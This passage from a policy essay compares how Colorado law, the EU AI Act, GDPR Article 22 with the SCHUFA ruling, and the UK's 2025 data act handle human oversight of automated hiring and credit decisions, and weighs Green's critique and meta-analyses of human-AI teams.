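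Under Colorado's approach, if the employer proves that the recruiter independently assessed the shortlist, the 49 unsuccessful people on it lose their right to another review, while the 950 below them keep theirs. This is odd but defensible, because the 49 have already had the independent assessment that the others are asking for.

The AI Act's oversight duty, by contrast, covers how the software treats every applicant, including the 950 whose rejections nobody looked at, but it does not require anyone to read a particular application or reconsider a rejection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation may do more for the 950, because their rejections are probably based solely on automated processing. The regulation restricts such decisions and often gives people the right to have a person intervene.

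None of the four laws requires a person to read an application before the employer rejects it, but under the AI Act a provider could tell employers to check a sample of the rejected applications. Suppose the software had wrongly rejected 19 strong candidates, or 2% of the 950. A recruiter could not find any of them by rereading the shortlist, but if she read 50 of the 950 at random, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one, for roughly the same work as reading the top 50.

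## Arguments for and against tying oversight to a list of sectors

All four laws in the vacancy example apply to the employer because each names employment. A legislator could instead require human oversight wherever software decides something important about a person, whether she wants a job, a loan or access to her own bank account. The EU already has such a rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

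### Why legislators name sectors

A company planning to sell CV-ranking software can find recruitment listed in Annex III before it writes any code. If the law covered any use that seriously affects people, the company would have to guess how a court would judge those effects. Businesses want this kind of certainty. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that Colorado's promise of lenient enforcement gave them "nothing concrete to plan against".

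A list gives companies only some certainty about whether the law applies to them. A Denver employer knows that hiring is covered, but may not know whether a score that counts for 10% of the decision has a material influence on it. Companies outside the listed sectors benefit most. A haulier that uses AI only to plan lorry routes can check the Colorado list and see that the law doesn't cover that use.

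EU legislators gave another reason in Article 7's criteria, which favour listing uses where people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out. A pupil cannot choose a different national exam the way a customer can cancel a film service whose recommendations they dislike.

How much people depend on a decision also varies within a sector. A surgeon with three job offers can ignore a rejection by ranking software. Annex III covers credit scoring but expressly excludes fraud detection, even though a family may be unable to pay the rent if fraud software freezes its bank account. Still, no law could base its requirements on how many offers each applicant has, so the sector is a rough but usable guide to dependence.

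Another argument concerns expertise. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) points out that a tool for doctors creates different risks from one for police or benefits officials, and that agencies need room to judge those risks themselves. An exams regulator, for instance, already knows how to compare markers.

Some agencies are much better equipped than others. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI policies. She would let agencies judge risks differently but wants them to follow consistent procedures. Under that approach, every agency might have to test its reviewers. An exam authority could use scripts that experts had already marked, and a police force could use photographs of people whose identities it knew.

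### Trivial tools, missed harms and general-purpose models

Critics say sector lists cover harmless software. Crenshaw asked Colorado to exclude programs that merely apply cut-offs set by people, because such programs exercise no discretion. Governor Newsom made a similar complaint about "innocuous tools" when he vetoed California's first bill on dismissals.

Crenshaw's exclusion would go too far. A program that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than six months uses no machine learning and exercises no discretion, but it shuts out people who were ill or caring for a child. A simple rule is easier to inspect than a complex model, but it can do just as much harm. Exempting software based on its effect, as Colorado does for routine scheduling, makes more sense, though every exemption brings back some of the uncertainty that a list is supposed to remove.

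Lists also leave out harmful uses. The EU's list omits plagiarism checks on coursework, most maps that direct police patrols, and the fraud software that froze the family's account. The European Commission can add some uses later, but only after someone notices the problem and argues for a change.

General-purpose models create a different difficulty, because a user can move into a high-impact use without anyone buying or approving new software. An official could use the same assistant to summarise a regulation and then to compare two candidates for promotion. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the US government's shared technology, launched a platform to spread such models across federal agencies. Langevin notes that the platform drew criticism because it could lead to hasty adoption without proper oversight.

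The list still covers this case, because promotion is a listed use whatever software the official chooses. But the case undermines the assumption that a provider or purchasing department can classify software before anyone uses it. The employer has to train staff to recognise when they have moved into a listed use. A law based on effects would have the same problem, because the official would still have to notice that her question could affect someone's career.

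### Compliance costs and existing discrimination law

Human oversight costs money whether the law requires it by sector or on some other basis. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the EU's package of digital reforms at €5 billion by 2029. That package also changes rules on cookies and data sharing, so the figure does not show what human oversight costs.

Some oversight costs don't depend on how many decisions an employer makes. If training and paperwork cost €20,000 a year, a firm that hires ten people a year pays €2,000 per hire, while one that hires 2,000 pays €10. Small firms therefore have more reason to complain about the cost, though they can avoid it by not using the software. Requiring oversight only in listed sectors also costs businesses less in total than requiring it in every sector.

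Companies' figures leave out the harm that mistakes do to other people. An employer's accounts include the reviewer's salary but not the months that a wrongly rejected applicant spends out of work. That harm justifies paying for oversight only if reviewers prevent such mistakes.

Opponents can also argue that discrimination law already applies to biased software, as Mobley's suit against Workday shows. But the suit also shows how long a claimant may wait for basic facts, and many serious errors have nothing to do with race, sex or age. Ofqual's 2020 model, for example, could take a top grade from an able pupil because of her school's past results.

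### Article 22: a rule for every sector

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. It identified three conditions, all of which must hold:

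- There is a decision.
- It is based solely on automated processing.
- It has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, along with online recruitment without any human intervention.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

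Article 22 and the AI Act's list cover different cases:

| Decision | Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects an applicant and nobody reads her application | Covered | Covered |
| A fixed rule automatically rejects applicants without a driving licence | Covered | Probably not, because the program may not be AI |
| Fraud software freezes a customer's account by itself | Probably covered | Not covered |
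| A recruiter reads every application with a software score at the top | Probably not covered | Covered |

The GDPR does not govern police investigations, but a separate EU directive places similar limits on automated decisions by law enforcement.

The word "solely" leaves the largest gap. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 restrict only solely automated decisions. Read literally, such a rule stops applying as soon as any person takes part, even an employee who confirms 300 rejections in ten minutes.

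European data protection authorities have issued guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The guidance addresses an employee who clicks to approve 300 decisions without reviewing them, but it does much less about a conscientious recruiter who spends five minutes on each application and still follows the score.

### How the SCHUFA ruling narrowed the gap

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores people by how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

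Nobody had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A German court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, two companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the process between them.

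The ruling kept the meaning of "solely" but placed the decision earlier, when SCHUFA's software produced the score with no person involved. A bank employee's later signature could not change that. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that people at the banks may have taken part but followed the scores in almost every case.

Suppose a testing company scores job applicants, and an employer rejects 196 of the 200 with low scores. The score would probably count as an automated decision, even if a recruiter signed every rejection. If the employer reads the applications and rejects only 120 of the 200, the argument for treating the score as an automated decision is much weaker, though the judgment does not set a percentage.

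It is uncertain how far the CJEU's credit-scoring ruling applies to an employer that runs its own ranking software. The court emphasised that three parties were involved and that the lender could not explain the score. But an employer could circumvent Article 22 just as easily by adding a recruiter who always follows the ranking. Hamburg's data protection commissioner likened AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

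Even read broadly, SCHUFA covers less than Colorado's test of material influence. A score that counts for 10% of a hiring decision could meet Colorado's test, but an employer that gives it so little weight hardly "draws strongly" on it, as SCHUFA requires.

### The UK's new rules and the EU's proposal

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions by software alone. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation.

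British employers can now let software reject job applicants without obtaining their consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. Employers must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The act is stricter about what counts as human involvement. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. If an employee confirms 300 rejections in ten minutes, those decisions would almost certainly count as solely automated. However, the act does not define "meaningful", and a minister can, with Parliament's approval, specify what qualifies. The UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance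 in March 2026.

The reform also gives companies less reason to pretend that a person is making the decision. A token reviewer lets a company get around a ban on automated decisions, but under the British rules it only lets the company avoid providing safeguards. The disadvantage is that an employer can now automate openly, and an applicant who wants a person to look at her case has to ask.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review has two legal functions. The rules on automated decisions don't apply if a housing officer really assesses a case before deciding it. If software decides alone, a later review by the same officer is one of the safeguards.

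The act gives police more freedom. For example, they can omit the usual safeguards where necessary to avoid harming an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" them, so a decision apparently falls outside that definition even if an officer had the opportunity and didn't use it.

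The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to justify fully automated lending. The digital rights network EDRi reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 of the GDPR, and it welcomed their removal.

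Member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to adopt its own in February, before the two sides negotiate, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply in the meantime.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Closing the gap left by bans on "solely" automated decisions helps people only if a real reviewer improves decisions, which Green doubts. Of the policies he surveyed that go beyond such bans, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that even those seven are unlikely to work.

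Oversight policies generally expect a reviewer to have authority to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green cites experimental evidence against each expectation. People with authority to override algorithms often do so in the wrong cases, explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

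Green also thinks these policies do harm, because they reassure the public about bad systems and direct blame at junior staff. After Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. Green replies that the chief was responsible for choosing the system and the software companies for supplying it. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion.

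In his view, the Loomis ruling contradicts itself. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the risk score had not changed it, yet the court valued such scores because they could improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing some decisions.

Green does not want to leave algorithms unsupervised. When justifying a system in advance, as he proposes, an agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since better accuracy cannot fix a tool that violates basic rights. He puts police facial recognition in that category. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

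| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would have to test them together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who will use the system. An agency planning to give judges a risk score would have to show that judges decide better with it, even if the score predicts reoffending accurately. The agency would publish its evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council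 approval for surveillance technology. The agency would continue monitoring the system after adopting it.

This would clearly improve on a rule that requires only that a reviewer exist. It would also have exposed the weakness in Ofqual's model before results day, if anyone had tested how the model treated the best pupils at weak schools. But a private employer has no city council to approve its software, so only the duty to produce evidence transfers easily to business. Small agencies may also lack the staff to run good experiments, and Langevin's account of their capacity suggests many would need a shared testing service.

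Green's general conclusion is a little too strong. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement about a particular output of an algorithm, so his criticism does not extend to system-wide monitoring, which he recommends. In his own evidence, staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Dane County judges also did better than the recommendations they were free to ignore. The evidence does not show that reviewers never help, but it does support making agencies prove that a reviewer helps.

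He also says a promising way to improve people's results is to ask them for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, using a measure called Hedges' g:

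g = (average result of the combination − average result of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out individual results are. Hedges' g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the combination scored about 5 points higher.

On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In the example, the combinations did about 6 points better than people alone and about 2 points worse than the better performer.

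The most important difference was who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
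|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Hiring and bail involve choosing between options, and the experiments found average losses on such tasks, which seems discouraging for oversight. But in hiring, nobody knows whether the recruiter or the software is better, since employers never see how the people they rejected would have performed. The experiments also measured only average performance, and a police supervisor who slightly slows routine identifications but prevents one wrongful arrest may be worth having even if she lowers average performance.

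*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, found the same pattern with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and combine studies, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Just 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office or court.

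Combinations of people and AI did better when each had a separate part of the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers would be more useful doing separate work than judging the same evidence again. A recruiter could call a former employer while the software checks licences, or a detective could find out where a suspect was while the software searches for similar faces.

### What human review is for as AI improves

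If AI becomes better than people at a task, having a person reconsider every output makes less sense. Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of those errors but wrongly reverses 5% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds 49 new errors and raises the total from 20 to 59.

Now suppose she reviews only appealed cases. Fifteen of the 20 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 85 people whose decisions were right. If she corrects 10 of the 15 and wrongly reverses four of the 85, the number of wrong decisions falls from 20 to 14. These invented figures show why a reviewer who makes a process worse by checking every case may improve it by checking selected cases.

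An appeal can also bring in facts that the software never had. If a warehouse conveyor jams and nobody records it, even a more capable model will lack that information, but the packer can supply it. Better models therefore weaken the case for having a person repeat the software's assessment more than they weaken the case for letting the affected person add evidence. Some people never appeal, so the organisation also needs to review a sample of unchallenged decisions.

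Human review serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone has to decide how many innocent defendants it is acceptable to detain to prevent one crime, or whether a pupil's illness should excuse a missed deadline. These are value judgments that a more accurate prediction does not settle. A person who loses her job or her liberty can also reasonably expect somebody to be accountable for the decision.

That accountability should extend to the people who chose the system. If only the last person to sign is responsible, better AI will make the problem Green describes worse, because that person will answer for a system they are less and less able to check. A recruiter can fairly answer for ignoring an applicant's letter, but her employer should answer for buying software without testing it and for giving her ten seconds per file.

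It is less clear whether the reviewer of an appeal should use AI. Colorado's rules forbid it, and the essay-marking results support some caution, because a second program may repeat the first one's mistake. But as models improve, a reviewer working without AI may miss something in a long file that software would have found. Colorado could let reviewers use software to search the file for relevant documents, but not to recommend a result.
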